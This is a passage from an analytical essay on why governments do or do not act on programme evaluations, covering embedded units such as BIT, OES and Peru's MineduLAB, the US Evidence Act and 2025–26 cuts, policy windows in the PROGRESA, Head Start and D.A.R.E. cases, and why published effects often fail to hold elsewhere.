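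The experiment also can't show that the research findings themselves persuaded the mayors, since a plain recommendation might have worked just as well. The session may have influenced mayors only by making them think about unpaid taxes, although they became no more likely to offer financial incentives for paying on time, which would have served the same goal.

The trial results did not influence the Dominican school principals, who were already under orders. Information may matter more to people who have yet to decide, like the mayors. It can also have unwelcome effects. Briscese and List (2024) found that policymakers who had expected too much of a programme lowered their expectations when they saw the evidence, but then wanted less experimentation.

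### Lack of information or resistance

Hjort and colleagues' results suggest that officials would often use evidence if someone brought it to them in a usable form. Published research often isn't in that form, so an official who reads it may still lack what they need to make a decision. Spohn and colleagues had a language model code nearly 16,000 research documents and found that only about 30% gave a programme's costs and fewer than 12% mentioned its political context.

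A less hopeful view is that officials have the evidence but resist it. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people interpret evidence to fit what they already want to believe. In *The role of evidence in politics*, Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) found that Danish politicians' prior attitudes influenced how they interpreted evidence. In *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, Christensen and Moynihan (2024) found that politicians resisted attempts to correct such biases more than the general public did. If that is typical, clearer reports will do little to change politicians' minds.

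Hjort and colleagues tested for a related bias and found that, on average, officials gave no extra weight to results that confirmed their expectations. But an official who guessed that a preschool programme would have a modest effect has no political position to defend, so the test is weak evidence about issues on which politicians have taken sides. Lee (2021), whose study Nakajima summarises, provides some evidence on those issues, finding that US elected officials listened to experts even on needle exchanges, rent control and bans on genetically modified crops.

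Resistance probably depends on both the issue and the person. Only 2.5% of Spohn and colleagues' respondents held elected office, and Toma and Bell's were federal employees, so we can learn little about politicians from either study. The 28% of Brazilian officials whose answers didn't change may have been resisting the evidence, but they may also have had good reasons to be confident, or have changed their views too little for the survey form to record.

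Neither explanation fits the US cities very well, because staff there usually remembered the results and the cities had dealt with political objections before the trials began.

### What survey choices leave out

Much of the evidence on how officials weigh studies comes from hypothetical choices, which can differ from real ones. In Spohn and colleagues' survey, being able to use existing processes raised the chance of a recommendation by only 5.4 points, far less than a large effect did. In the city trials, an existing letter seemed to matter more for adoption than a large effect, although the measures aren't the same. The results may differ because recommending a programme in a survey creates no work, while adopting one does.

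The surveys also present all the relevant facts to one person at once. Toma and Bell point out that real funding decisions can take months or years and often involve several people, which could make officials either more or less sensitive to impact. Response rates were low, at 13% for Toma and Bell and 0.7% for Spohn and colleagues, and the officials who replied may well have been more interested in research than those who didn't.

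Vivalt and Coville partly avoided the problem by using real money. They asked 308 of their respondents to divide funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and told them that one randomly chosen person's division would take effect. Cash transfers received 36% on average. Higher estimates of the transfers' effect raised this share by 7 percentage points, and wider confidence intervals lowered it by 8. Respondents therefore took uncertainty into account, but less than Vivalt and Coville calculate they should have. However, the money came from outside the respondents' own budgets, and none of them had to run the programme they chose.

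## Evaluation units inside government

An official who learns of a result at a conference still has to find the money, staff and routine to act on it. Some governments have tried to make this easier with embedded units, which are teams of evaluators that work inside government or in standing partnership with an agency. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government, is one such unit, but those with the longest records test ordinary public services.

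### Three kinds of embedded unit

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) began in 2010 as a central team serving many departments, based in the British prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office. Its managing director, Owain Service, described its terms in Nesta's *The Behavioural Insights Team and randomised controlled trials*. The team would close after two years unless it earned back ten times its cost, spread behavioural science across government and transformed at least two areas of policy. Its biggest early successes were small changes that raised departments' revenue, such as rewording tax letters. BIT provided the ideas and the trial methods, but the departments sent the letters and could keep or drop the new wording.

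The Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES) does similar work for US federal agencies. It is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing. OES agrees on a question with a partner agency and writes down how it will analyse the data. A second analyst later repeats the analysis from the raw data. GSA's *Capacity Assessment for Evaluation and Evidence Building* (2025) reports that OES shares all its findings, including null and negative ones. Only the partner agency can change the programme. According to OES's *Opportunities to join the OES team*, the office has completed over 100 impact evaluations, and many of its evaluators are on loan from universities, which keep paying them and reclaim most of the cost.

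Other units serve a single ministry. Peru's education ministry set up MineduLAB in 2014 with help from J-PAL and Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), two organisations that promote randomised trials. J-PAL's *A government innovation lab to improve education* describes how the lab picks its questions. Each year the ministry names its priorities and invites proposals. A board of academics screens the proposals for relevance and the feasibility of a trial, and the ministry's Secretary of Strategic Planning chooses among those that pass. Outside researchers, who had to find their own funding, then run the trial with a lab team of four people, according to IPA. Both the ministry and the researchers can publish the result, but the ministry office in charge of the programme has to put it into practice.

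In a standing partnership, an outside organisation works with the same agencies over several years, as BIT did with the US cities after it left the British government. BIT and the city department chose each test together, but only the department could keep sending the letter.

So in all these arrangements the evaluators depend on someone else to act. Even MineduLAB had to hand its text messages about school maintenance to the agency that ran the maintenance programme.

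### The argument for embedding

If three premises hold, officials should act on an embedded unit's results more often than on an outsider's. The first is that insiders choose questions the agency can act on. The second is that they can use the agency's records and delivery systems, so their trials are cheap and test something the agency can deliver. The third is that they are present when officials make the decision.

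The claim about questions has reasonable support. GSA interviewed 13 people from across the agency in spring 2025, and they thought evidence was especially likely to influence decisions when it matched leaders' priorities. GSA's *FY 2026 Annual Evaluation Plan* (2025) places each of its three topics (office occupancy, AI chat tools and disputes over contracts) under a priority that the agency's leaders had set.

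But leaders can care about a topic without still having a decision to make about it. GSA was already working towards offering its AI chat tool to other agencies when it planned the evaluation. The findings may well improve the tool, but they might not affect whether GSA offers it.

An evaluation unit inside a ministry doesn't necessarily ask useful questions either. Roggero Solari (2023), in *Reflexiones sobre Innovación Pública*, reviewed MineduLAB's summaries of nine innovations and concluded that their designers had treated them as academic pilots rather than as future policies. In On Think Tanks' *Beyond the Hype* (2024), a long-serving civil servant complained that the lab had been "parachuted into the ministry" without consulting the team that already handled evidence there.

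The evidence is better on data and delivery. MineduLAB's first nine trials all measured results with records the government already kept. One of them, Deciding for a Better Future, used videos about the benefits of staying in school, much like the Dominican ones. Teachers showed them in ordinary tutoring sessions, at about five US cents per pupil. Espinoza Iglesias (2023) reports in *MineduLAB* that the trial covered more than 2,600 urban schools and that dropout was 3% where pupils saw the videos and 4.8% elsewhere. Few outside researchers could afford a trial of that size.

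A separate rural trial in 250 schools had a larger effect, with dropout of 7.5% compared with 14.7%. This version included tablets and home visits, and cost $2 per pupil and $5 per parent. In 2018 the ministry expanded the version of the programme that its existing system could deliver, using the tutoring rules for full-day secondary schools. The rural trial had worked with the last two years of primary school.

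It is less clear that being present helps. MineduLAB began under Jaime Saavedra, a minister who had been a researcher. On Think Tanks reports that the lab kept its influence under him and two like-minded successors but then became isolated from political and budget decisions. This account relies largely on conversations with people in the field, but Roggero Solari also blames staff turnover and political crisis for the lapse of several innovations. In the US cities, DellaVigna and colleagues found an adoption rate of 33% where the main staff member from the trial still worked for the city and 19% where that person had left. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample may have been too small to detect a real difference.

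Even an embedded unit can deliver results too late. Some of the people GSA interviewed worried that OES's careful process would take longer than their leaders could wait.

### What Peru kept

*MineduLAB* (Granda Sandoval, 2023) reports the ministry's own count of 15 innovations between 2014 and 2023, of which eight had positive results and three were scaled up. Former senior staff told On Think Tanks in 2022 that the ministry had scaled up four of 21. Both rates are about a fifth, somewhat below the 27% in the US cities. Expanding a program nationally is harder than getting one department to keep using a letter, so the lower rate doesn't show that the lab did worse. But under both forms of embedding, well under half of the results were used.

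The three successes also differ a good deal in how long they lasted. The clearest success is a text-message scheme that reminded school managers to spend their maintenance money and report on it. J-PAL says 54,238 managers received the messages in 2017. Roggero Solari found the scheme still running in 2023 and noted that the ministry had included the messages in its operating plans since 2016. This fits the pattern in the US cities, because sending the messages had become part of somebody's yearly work.

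Accounts differ on what happened to the videos. The ministry reports that 2,001 schools took part in 2018 and that public television broadcast two of the sessions in 2020. Roggero Solari says that the ministry forgot the programme after its second use, partly because it was hard to get the videos to schools on time and check that teachers showed them. The ministry's account is more detailed, but IPA describes the 2018 rollout as covering every full-day public school, so the 2,001 may include every school that was required to show the videos. As in the Dominican Republic, they may not all have done so.

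The third success, a lesson teaching pupils that effort can develop intelligence, spread to more regions in 2016 and then stopped, according to Roggero Solari. In 2023, the ministry still counted it as scaled up. A scheme of letters and banners for schools with perfect staff attendance had no effect on teachers' presence in its trial, but Roggero Solari reports that it continued as policy from 2018 to 2022.

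We don't know what the ministry would have done with the same results from outsiders. A fair test would compare similar trials run by embedded and outside evaluators, and the existing evidence is much weaker. *Putting it all together* (Irwin and Nightingale, 2022) cites a 2014 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. Agencies with their own evaluation offices reported using results more in their decisions. But this use was self-reported, and the agencies may have set up the offices because they already valued evidence.

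The argument for embedding evaluators therefore seems right about the cost and feasibility of trials, but it leaves out a step. Someone with authority over the programme has to make the tested version part of the agency's routine, and an embedded evaluator usually can't do that.

### The 2018 Evidence Act

The United States has tried to make evaluation routine by law. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, usually called the Evidence Act, requires large federal agencies to appoint an evaluation officer and adopt an evaluation policy. Each agency must also write a learning agenda listing the questions it wants evidence on over the next few years, publish an annual evaluation plan, and periodically assess its capacity to carry out evaluations. The law doesn't require agencies to act on their findings.

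In the 2014 GAO report, only seven agencies had a high-level official responsible for evaluation, and only a quarter had agency-wide policies on matters such as study design and evaluator independence. By November 2024, 95% of large agencies had published learning agendas, according to the Data Foundation, a US non-profit that promotes the use of data in government. In its survey, 83% of federal evaluation officials said the Act was helping their agencies achieve their missions.

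These figures show that agencies complied and that evaluation officials approved of the Act, but not that agencies made different decisions. The officials' approval isn't surprising, since the Act gave many of them their role. In an earlier survey report, the Data Foundation recommended making evaluation officers full-time and setting clear expectations about when agencies would use evaluations in decisions, which suggests that both were often missing.

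The Act also lets agencies choose easier kinds of study. OES completed 21 evaluations of GSA's own programmes in fiscal years 2022 to 2025. Thirteen were descriptive, and only four measured outcomes or impact.

### The costs of working inside

GSA calls OES "quasi-independent", which seems fair. Advance analysis plans and repeat analyses make it hard to skew a result, but they don't protect the choice of question from political influence. GSA's *FY27 Annual Evidence Plan* (2026) links its question about the use of office space to a presidential priority named "Shrink the Government and Eliminate Waste". Elected leaders are entitled to set priorities, but a unit that takes its questions from those priorities is unlikely to ask whether they are good ideas.

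Embedded units also tend to study small questions, partly because they keep trials cheap by using existing records and delivery systems. Trials run this way usually test a letter, a message or a short lesson. MineduLAB made low cost a condition of selection. The book chapter *MineduLab, the Innovation Laboratory for a Cost-Effective Educational Policy in Peru* concludes that this won the support of senior officials but limited the lab's capacity to innovate.

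BIT met the same limit. Service reported that the team had, by its own estimate, returned more than 100 times its cost in its first two years, but admitted that it hadn't completely transformed whole policy areas. The tax trials behind its best-known success had "advanced the payment" of over £200 million, so at least some of that money would presumably have arrived later anyway. A unit that must prove its worth in two years has good reason to prefer such projects, and the US cities' preference for changes to existing letters would give it another.

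There is less evidence that agencies hide their failures. IPA's list of MineduLAB trials includes several disappointing ones. Booklets comparing schools' results made no significant difference to test scores, and certificates for top-performing schools had no significant impact. In 2024, however, On Think Tanks noted that the newest publication on the lab's website dated from 2018, though this may be due to neglect rather than concealment.

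Officials can also avoid bad news by not asking for an evaluation. One person told GSA that colleagues were reluctant to work with OES because they feared a new team would judge their programme. A rule that OES must publish everything doesn't stop officials from avoiding a trial, and may make them warier of starting one.

### Closures and cuts in 2025 and 2026

A unit inside government can also lose its place there. BIT left on good terms. In 2014 it became a company owned by its employees, the government and the innovation charity Nesta. The Cabinet Office promised in *‘Nudge Unit’ forming mutual joint venture* (2014) that BIT's work for it would continue at the same level. Departments later built their own teams, as Halpern, BIT's chief executive, described in *Finding the 'unicorns'* (2019). The American closures of 2025 were much more abrupt.

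Development Innovation Ventures, the USAID fund discussed earlier, was among the first to close. USAID's *DIV Annual APS*, an official funding notice, brought the deadline for the fund's 2025 call forward from October to 27 January, citing the president's order on foreign aid. The fund closed soon afterwards and reopened in February 2026 as a private non-profit, the DIV Fund, with $48 million from two donors. Fortune (2026) reports that the fund hopes to give out $25 million a year, a little more than half its old budget. Inside USAID, it could sometimes persuade other departments to support its projects. It now hopes to persuade the World Bank and foreign governments, which have no particular obligation to listen.

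The Institute of Education Sciences (IES), the research arm of the US Department of Education, survived but lost most of its staff. GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences*, published on 1 December 2026, found that 170 of its 192 staff had left by January 2026, mostly through layoffs. The department also ended 108 IES contracts without consulting the institute's acting director, including some for legally required studies. IES began to rebuild in September 2025, and at least seven of its new recruits were people it had laid off. GAO found that it still had no workforce plan.

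The institute's money also arrived late. *After Months of Standstill, Ed. Dept. Announces New Federal Research Funding* (Sawchuk and Lieberman, 2026) reported that the White House withheld some $224 million of its 2025 funding until May 2026. In August 2026 the institute announced its first competition for research grants in more than 15 months. *Ed. Dept. Meets Research Spending Deadline* (Lieberman, 2026) reported that by 30 September it had spent its remaining expiring funds, more than $170 million. But as of mid-August the White House had still released none of the $53.7 million for the regional laboratories that help states and school districts use research.

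The Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES) was still open and recruiting in June 2026, although GSA had lost staff in 2025 and interviewees said this left less time for evaluation. *Apply for an OES Evaluation Fellowship!* (2026) also announced talks about the office's work with the Social Security Administration (SSA) and the Small Business Administration (SBA). In spring 2025, the Data Foundation had reported that SSA had disbanded its evaluation office and SBA had removed its whole evaluation staff. A central team may therefore preserve some capacity when agencies lose their own, although OES's work with these two agencies could have begun before the cuts.

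On Think Tanks suggests that a legal basis protects a unit. Peru's social development ministry went through the same political changes as the education ministry, but its evidence unit kept its position, partly because the law that established the ministry gives it that function. The American experience suggests this protection is limited. IES has had its own statute since 2002, and the Evidence Act was in force when the cuts began. Still, the department kept 20 posts that it thought necessary to meet the institute's legal duties. That kept the institute in existence, but within months its officials had decided that it lacked skills it needed.

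## Political timing and the use of evidence

An evaluation office with secure funding can still finish a good study at a time when nobody can act on it. Discussions of this problem usually start from the idea of a policy window, which the American political scientist John Kingdon set out in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984).

### Policy windows

Kingdon studied why some subjects get the government's attention and others don't, using 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Problems become prominent when an indicator worsens or a disaster happens. Proposals circulate among specialists, often for years before anyone powerful is interested. Politics changes with elections, the public mood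 and the strength of interest groups. A window for change opens when a prominent problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, but someone has to connect them before attention moves elsewhere.

This predicts that a result that is ready when a window opens will count for more than a better one a year later. Suppose, in the model of belief described earlier, that an official's uncertainty about a policy's effect (σ₀) is 2 percentage points. A quick trial with a standard error of 2 points should get half the weight in the official's new estimate, and a larger trial with a standard error of 1 point should get 80%. But if the legislature votes before the larger trial is finished, that trial gets no weight in the vote. If the law comes up for renewal only every five years, the better result may have no chance to affect it for another four years.

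The standard objection to Kingdon's idea of policy windows is that they are easier to identify afterwards than to forecast. If a reform passes, we can say the window was open, and if it fails, that the window was closed or that nobody used it, so the idea predicts very little. This objection seems right about windows that follow a scandal or a disaster. It is weaker for elections, budgets and the expiry dates of laws, which Kingdon also counted as windows, because an evaluator can look those up years ahead. Even then, the evaluator knows only that officials will have to decide something, and they may have no intention of changing course.

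### PROGRESA and the 2000 election

From August 1997, the Mexican anti-poverty programme PROGRESA paid cash to mothers in poor villages if their children attended school and the family went for health check-ups. Mexican presidents serve one six-year term, and new ones tended to replace their predecessor's anti-poverty scheme with their own, as Ernesto Zedillo, then president, had done with Solidarity. Santiago Levy, a deputy finance minister who helped design PROGRESA, explained in *Progress Against Poverty* (2006) that he and his colleagues wanted a credible evaluation partly so that the programme would survive the next change of government.

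The government couldn't start everywhere at once, which made a randomised trial possible. Of 506 villages, 320 received payments from spring 1998 and the other 186 waited until about the end of 1999. The International Food Policy Research Institute, an independent organisation based in Washington, reported its results during 2000. Its findings included a rise in girls' secondary school enrolment of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points, from a base of 67%. In July 2000 the governing party lost the presidency for the first time in 71 years. Vicente Fox took office in December, kept the programme, extended it to the cities and in 2002 renamed it Oportunidades.

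The results were ready at the right moment, and past practice suggests a new president might well have scrapped the programme. But there are other good explanations for its survival. It already reached about 2.6 million families, up from 300,000 at the end of 1997, and any president would have found it hard to stop paying them. Most of that growth came before the results, so the evaluation can't explain it. Levy also stayed in government under Fox, as head of the social security institute. In 2002 the Inter-American Development Bank lent Mexico $1 billion to expand the programme, although the evaluation may have made the bank more willing to lend.

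The evaluation probably made it easier for Fox to defend a rival party's programme, but we can't tell whether he would have closed it otherwise. The programme's extension to the cities may be a better example of evidence influencing a decision than its survival, because Fox could have kept it in the villages without taking money from anyone. The evidence did not protect the programme permanently. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador ended it in 2019, when there was far more favourable research on it than in 2000.

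### The Head Start Impact Study

Head Start, the US federal preschool programme for poor children, had been running for 33 years when Congress ordered a national study of its effects in October 1998. In autumn 2002, at centres with more applicants than places, researchers randomly chose which of nearly 5,000 three- and four-year-olds would be offered a place. The Department of Health and Human Services published first-year results in 2005, the main report in January 2010 and a follow-up to third grade at the end of 2012. Children offered a place did somewhat better on early language and literacy at the end of the Head Start year. By the end of first grade hardly any differences remained, and the third-grade results were similar.

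Congress had meanwhile renewed the Head Start law in December 2007, when only the modestly encouraging first-year results were available. The new law raised the qualifications required of teachers and made weaker local providers compete for their grants. The finding that the gains faded came out two years later, too late to inform the law. The next renewal was due in 2012, but Congress let the date pass and kept funding the programme through annual budgets, which rose from about $7 billion in 2010 to over $12 billion in 2024.

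Each annual budget was another chance to use the results, so the long wait for them is a weak explanation for the government's response. Political conditions also looked favourable in one respect. Besharov (2009), in *From the Great Society to Continuous Improvement Government*, recalls that Barack Obama had promised in his campaign to set up a White House "SWAT team" to look for waste and inefficiency in federal programmes. But Obama also wanted to expand early education, and his administration treated the 2010 findings as a reason to improve Head Start's quality. Besharov had urged a similar shift, from asking whether a programme works to asking what would make it better, but the Impact Study was much better suited to answering the first question.

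Head Start's supporters also had reasonable grounds to doubt the study. About a third of the children who took up an offered place would otherwise have gone to another preschool, so the study partly compared Head Start with other preschools. Earlier comparisons of siblings had found benefits in later life, which early test scores might miss. The study seems to have had little effect on whether the programme continued, but it isn't obvious that the results justified ending it.

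### How D.A.R.E. spread

The case of D.A.R.E., the police-led drug education programme, fits Kingdon's account more closely. The Los Angeles police started it in 1983, as public alarm about drugs was growing, so they had a simple proposal ready at the right time. According to Youth Today's *A DAREing Rescue* (2001), a developer of an earlier curriculum, Project Smart, complained that D.A.R.E. had borrowed a version his team had already overhauled because it wasn't working. But a 1986 study for the National Institute of Justice found positive results, and the Justice Department then gave D.A.R.E. $140,000 to expand across the country.

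D.A.R.E. also benefited from federal funding rules. Schools needed a "comprehensive" drug prevention programme to qualify for certain grants, and many chose D.A.R.E. to meet the requirement, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. A single favourable study published while policymakers were receptive seems to have helped the programme more than a series of better, unfavourable studies hurt it over the following decade.

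The first results from a national study, released in 1993, showed no reduction in drug use, and D.A.R.E. attacked them publicly. Ten years later, GAO's *Youth Illicit Drug Use Prevention* (2003) reviewed six long-term evaluations from Colorado, Illinois and Kentucky that followed pupils for two to ten years. None found a significant difference in illicit drug use. Two found stronger anti-drug attitudes about a year after the lessons, but these faded. In three of the six, the comparison group had received other drug education, so those results show only that D.A.R.E. did no better than the alternative, not that it had no effect. D.A.R.E. was still operating in about 80% of school districts.

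### Why districts kept it

Weiss at first assumed that local officials didn't know about the evaluations. Starting in 2001, she and her team studied 16 school districts in four states where researchers had already carried out large evaluations of D.A.R.E. Half of the districts were using the programme. Berman and Fox (2009), in *The Complicated Relationship between Research and Practice*, report that few of the people interviewed had read the research, but almost all had seen press coverage of it and knew roughly what it had found.

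*Good reasons for ignoring good evaluation* (Birkeland, Murphy-Graham and Weiss, 2005) reports officials' reasons for continuing D.A.R.E. Some had never expected much from the program. A school board member in Massachusetts thought it "silly" to suppose that D.A.R.E. alone would lower drug use. This is a realistic view of a course that takes one hour a week, but it also raises the question of whether that hour could be better used.

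Others valued the contact between pupils, schools and the police. One police chief said he only had to pick up the phone if he needed anything from the schools. After the Columbine shootings, D.A.R.E. officers at a nearby Colorado high school helped reassure pupils that it was safe to return. This seems the most defensible reason for supporting D.A.R.E., because the evaluations mostly measured drug use and provided little evidence about cooperation between institutions. The case that the contact had a lasting effect on pupils is weaker. Berman and Fox note that, in the Illinois evaluation, improvements in attitudes to the police wore off within a year or two.

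Many officials also believed their own D.A.R.E. programme was better than most. Some must have been right, since an average effect near zero is compatible with a few good programmes. But they were relying on anecdotes, and officials running the worst programmes could easily have believed the same.

Dennis Rosenbaum, who led the Illinois evaluation, rejected the appeal to side benefits because D.A.R.E. had promoted itself only as drug prevention. That is a fair criticism of the organisation, but a district can sensibly value a programme for reasons its promoters didn't advertise. Weiss concluded that the districts had kept D.A.R.E. out of "rationality and rationalization", and the interviews support both. A district that sincerely wanted better relations with the police would presumably have compared D.A.R.E. with other ways of improving them, and Berman and Fox mention no district that did.

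The evaluations did change some decisions. Six of the districts had dropped D.A.R.E. shortly before the study, and the negative findings played a part in each decision. In a Massachusetts town the team called Orchard Grove, a persistent local critic used them to persuade the governing board to end the programme against the school superintendent's wishes. In "Marlboro", Kentucky, the city manager and a police lieutenant already thought D.A.R.E. was ineffective, and newspaper stories about the research reinforced that view. The findings seem to have changed the decision in Orchard Grove, but the Marlboro officials might have dropped the programme anyway.

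### Tying federal money to evidence

The research requirement for federal drug-prevention grants took effect on 1 July 1998 under the U.S. Department of Education's *Safe and Drug-Free Schools Program* (1998). That year, the government left D.A.R.E. off a preliminary list of effective and promising approaches, and in 2002 Congress wrote the list into law over D.A.R.E.'s objections. The law did not explicitly ban D.A.R.E., but many local officials thought it did, and Berman and Fox describe the omission as an important factor in some districts' decisions to drop the programme. Weiss and her co-authors coined the term "imposed use" for this kind of response.

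It is hard to say how much of the change was due to the funding rule. The Illinois evaluation also came out in 1998. Its finding that D.A.R.E. was associated with more drug use among suburban pupils was widely reported, and a House subcommittee told the organisation to revise its curriculum. Seattle's police chief had decided to drop the programme in 1996, before the rule existed. Notes from Weiss's guest lecture on the study, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, include another explanation, that teenage drug use no longer seemed the crisis it had been in the early 1980s. In Kingdon's terms, the problem that had opened the window was fading. Comparing districts that depended on the federal grants with similar districts that didn't would help to separate these causes.

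Imposed use helped mainly by reaching places where years of bad publicity had not been enough. It may also have given officials a way to end the programme without criticising their local police. D.A.R.E. also had to respond. A new curriculum funded by a private foundation also failed to produce good results. The organisation then decided that it was a "dissemination vehicle rather than a curriculum", in the words of *Public Health Implications of Cannabis Legalization*, and looked for an approved programme to deliver. It chose *keepin' it REAL*, which had the top rating on a federal registry.

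That choice also shows a weakness of approved lists, which is that a programme can keep its approved status after its teachers, pupils and content have all changed. *Fidelity of D.A.R.E. Officers’ Delivery of “keepin’ it REAL”* points out that the earlier trials tested a middle-school course taught by ordinary teachers, whereas D.A.R.E. uses police officers and also teaches younger children. Researchers compared a version adapted for fifth-graders with a control group and found no preventive effect.

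The evidence behind the listed programmes was often weak. Gandhi, Murphy-Graham and colleagues (2007), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, examined the research that seven best-practice lists had used to select five model programmes. They found little evidence that the programmes had substantially affected drug use by the time they ended, and very few studies that found substantial effects later. GAO noted that the developers themselves had submitted many of the programmes for review. Gorman and Huber suggested that some listed programmes might differ from D.A.R.E. mainly in how their evaluators had analysed and reported the data. If so, some districts replaced D.A.R.E., whose null results were well documented, with a programme that nobody had tested as rigorously.

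*Prevalence and Implementation Fidelity of Research-Based Prevention Programs in Public Schools* (Crosse, Williams and colleagues, 2011), a later federal review, applied a stricter standard. The reviewers started with 317 programmes from existing lists and found good evidence of effectiveness for 19. They also excluded programmes that were irrelevant to the study or lacked the materials for wider use, so the rest weren't all failures. But a district that picked a programme from one of the lists couldn't assume that strong evidence supported it.

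The Department of Education had relaxed the rule before it took effect. Of the 19 people and organisations that commented on the draft, several said that too few programmes qualified, and one warned of a "cartel". In response, the department also allowed programmes that only showed promise, as long as the schools using them evaluated the outcomes. Schools that faithfully copied a proven programme didn't have to measure outcomes, so they might never learn whether it worked for their own pupils. They were also told not to combine the best parts of several programmes. This makes sense if a programme has been tested as a whole, but it leaves little room for the local judgement that Weiss wanted to protect.

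Compliance also seems to have been poor. As noted earlier, under 10% of all prevention programmes in 2004–05 were research-based, though about 41% of schools had at least one such programme, according to Crosse and colleagues. The research-based share was also small among programmes paid for by the federal grants, although the funding data had large gaps. Since the rule also allowed promising programmes, more schools may have obeyed it than these figures suggest. Delivery was much better where staff were well trained, with 61% of the research-based courses meeting the minimum standards where initial training was high-quality, compared with 33% where it was poor.

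In the same survey, roughly one school in ten reported using D.A.R.E. The questionnaire didn't list it, so the true figure is probably higher. The organisation claimed at the time to be in about 75% of school districts, but a district counts even if only a few of its schools take part. By either measure, the rule had not removed D.A.R.E. from schools. Nor did the rule last. Congress ended the grants from 2010, and the federal registry is now largely defunct. According to *D.A.R.E./keepin’ it REAL elementary curriculum*, D.A.R.E. programmes still reach more than 1.2 million American pupils.

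### Telling bad timing from opposition

A government may not use an evaluation result because it arrived after the decision, because no decision was pending, or because it arrived on time but was bad news for a coalition that wanted the programme to continue. The evaluator sees the same outcome in each case, but the remedies differ. A faster study helps only when the result would otherwise arrive too late. If no decision is pending, someone has to keep the result available until one comes up, or get one scheduled. Neither remedy helps much when a coalition wants to keep the programme despite the result.

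| Obstacle | When the result appears | At the next decision |
|---|---|---|
| Too late | Officials wanted it, but have already committed themselves | They use it |
| Nobody is deciding | Little reaction, with no vote, renewal or budget choice due | They use it if someone brings it back |
| Threat to a coalition | Supporters attack the study or lobby against it | They resist it again, except where supporters are weak |

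The best evidence of whether officials ignored a study because it came too late is what they do the next time the decision comes up. Head Start's 2010 results were too late for the 2007 law, but more than a decade of budgets followed, so lateness can't be the whole explanation. Dated records of what officials asked for and when they committed to a decision would also help. For example, an official who complains that a study came too late, but never asked when it would be finished, probably wasn't waiting for it.

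Another sign of a coalition can be that it welcomes favourable findings and attacks unfavourable ones. The Justice Department funded D.A.R.E.'s expansion after one favourable study, while the unfavourable findings of 1993 drew public criticism for years. Rosenbaum says D.A.R.E. also used lawyers to sue or threaten its critics. But opposition to a study doesn't prove that the study is sound, and a programme's opponents may have their own coalition. Virginia DCJS, the state's criminal justice department, found that groups had lobbied both for and against D.A.R.E. for decades, which made it hard to tell research from advocacy.

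Comparing districts would be more informative. If districts with close ties between schools and police kept D.A.R.E. while others with the same information dropped it, the coalition between schools and police probably mattered. If districts dropped it mainly when a contract or grant came up for renewal, timing probably mattered more. Weiss's 16 districts are too few to settle this, and her team chose them so that half were using the programme.

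None of these comparisons can separate a coalition's resistance from reasonable doubt, because officials who value good relations with the police will keep the programme in either case. Telling the two apart requires asking officials, before the results arrive, what finding would change their minds. Weiss's team could only ask for reasons eight years after the first national findings, when the officials already had a decision to defend.

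## Why results may not hold elsewhere or at scale

The worry that a policy "may not work here" is often sound, even though an official may be using it as an excuse to set aside a good trial. A trial measures the effect of one version of a policy, run by one organisation, on one group of people at one time. External validity is the extent to which the result holds when any of these changes. Even a trial that measures its own effect accurately may not predict what the policy would do in another town.

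Results may fail to carry over because the next town has different people or a different organisation delivers the policy. Giving the policy to everyone may raise prices or use up the supply of good staff. The places that host trials may be unusually promising. Sometimes the published effect was too large. An official who relies on that figure will be just as disappointed, although this isn't strictly a problem of external validity, since a repeat in the same place would also fall short.

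### Published effects that were too large

The clearest evidence of inflated effects comes from trials of nudges like those the US cities tested. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two nudge units working with US governments. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the government trials.

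The government sample included every failed trial because the units kept records of all their trials, but the journal sample probably left many out. In the 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos found that more than four times as many journal papers had a best result just above the usual significance threshold as just below it. There was no such jump in the government trials. Researchers seem not to submit insignificant results, or journals reject them.

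This selection distorts results most when trials are small. The median treatment group had 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the government ones. A typical journal trial had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was 6.3 points or larger. That implies a standard error of about 2.25 points, so an estimate had to reach about 4.4 points to be significant. If the true effect was 1.4 points, any significant improvement found by such a trial would overstate the effect at least threefold.

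DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between journal and government trial results to selective publication, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, journal trials used more face-to-face contact, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails. The 70% figure is less certain than the gap itself because it depends on a statistical model of unpublished studies. But the larger journal trials found effects of around 1 percentage point, much like the government's, which supports the selective publication explanation.

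An official who suspects that a published nudge effect is overstated is therefore probably right. The nudge can still be worth using, because rewording a letter to gain 1.4 points costs almost nothing. People with experience of the unpublished trials seem to know roughly what to expect. When asked to predict the average effect in the government trials, the median forecaster guessed 4 points, while the median nudge practitioner guessed 1.95.

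### Different people and unusual places

The company Opower mailed American households reports that compared their electricity use with their neighbours'. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) uses results from 111 randomised trials of these reports, covering 8.6 million households. At the first ten sites, the reports cut electricity use by about 1.7% on average, but households that used a lot of electricity compared with their neighbours saved more. Homes with electric heating also saved about one percentage point more than other homes, so the same reports should save less in a town where most people heat with gas.

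Adjusting for differences between the people at each site may not be enough to predict a program's effect elsewhere. Allcott adjusted for them when he used data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites, where the program had worked, to predict the average saving at the next 101. The actual saving was 1.26%, and his two predictions were too high by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points, or roughly one third and one half of the actual saving.

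The early sites were unusual in ways that the household data didn't capture. Electricity companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more strongly. Companies also tended to start with their heaviest users, then expand to people with less to save. This could happen without any dishonesty, since it made sense to start with the most responsive customers. Allcott points out that choosing trial sites at random would have given a better forecast. Even so, a trial from another site predicted a site's savings better than non-experimental data from the site itself, so he doesn't recommend giving up on trials.

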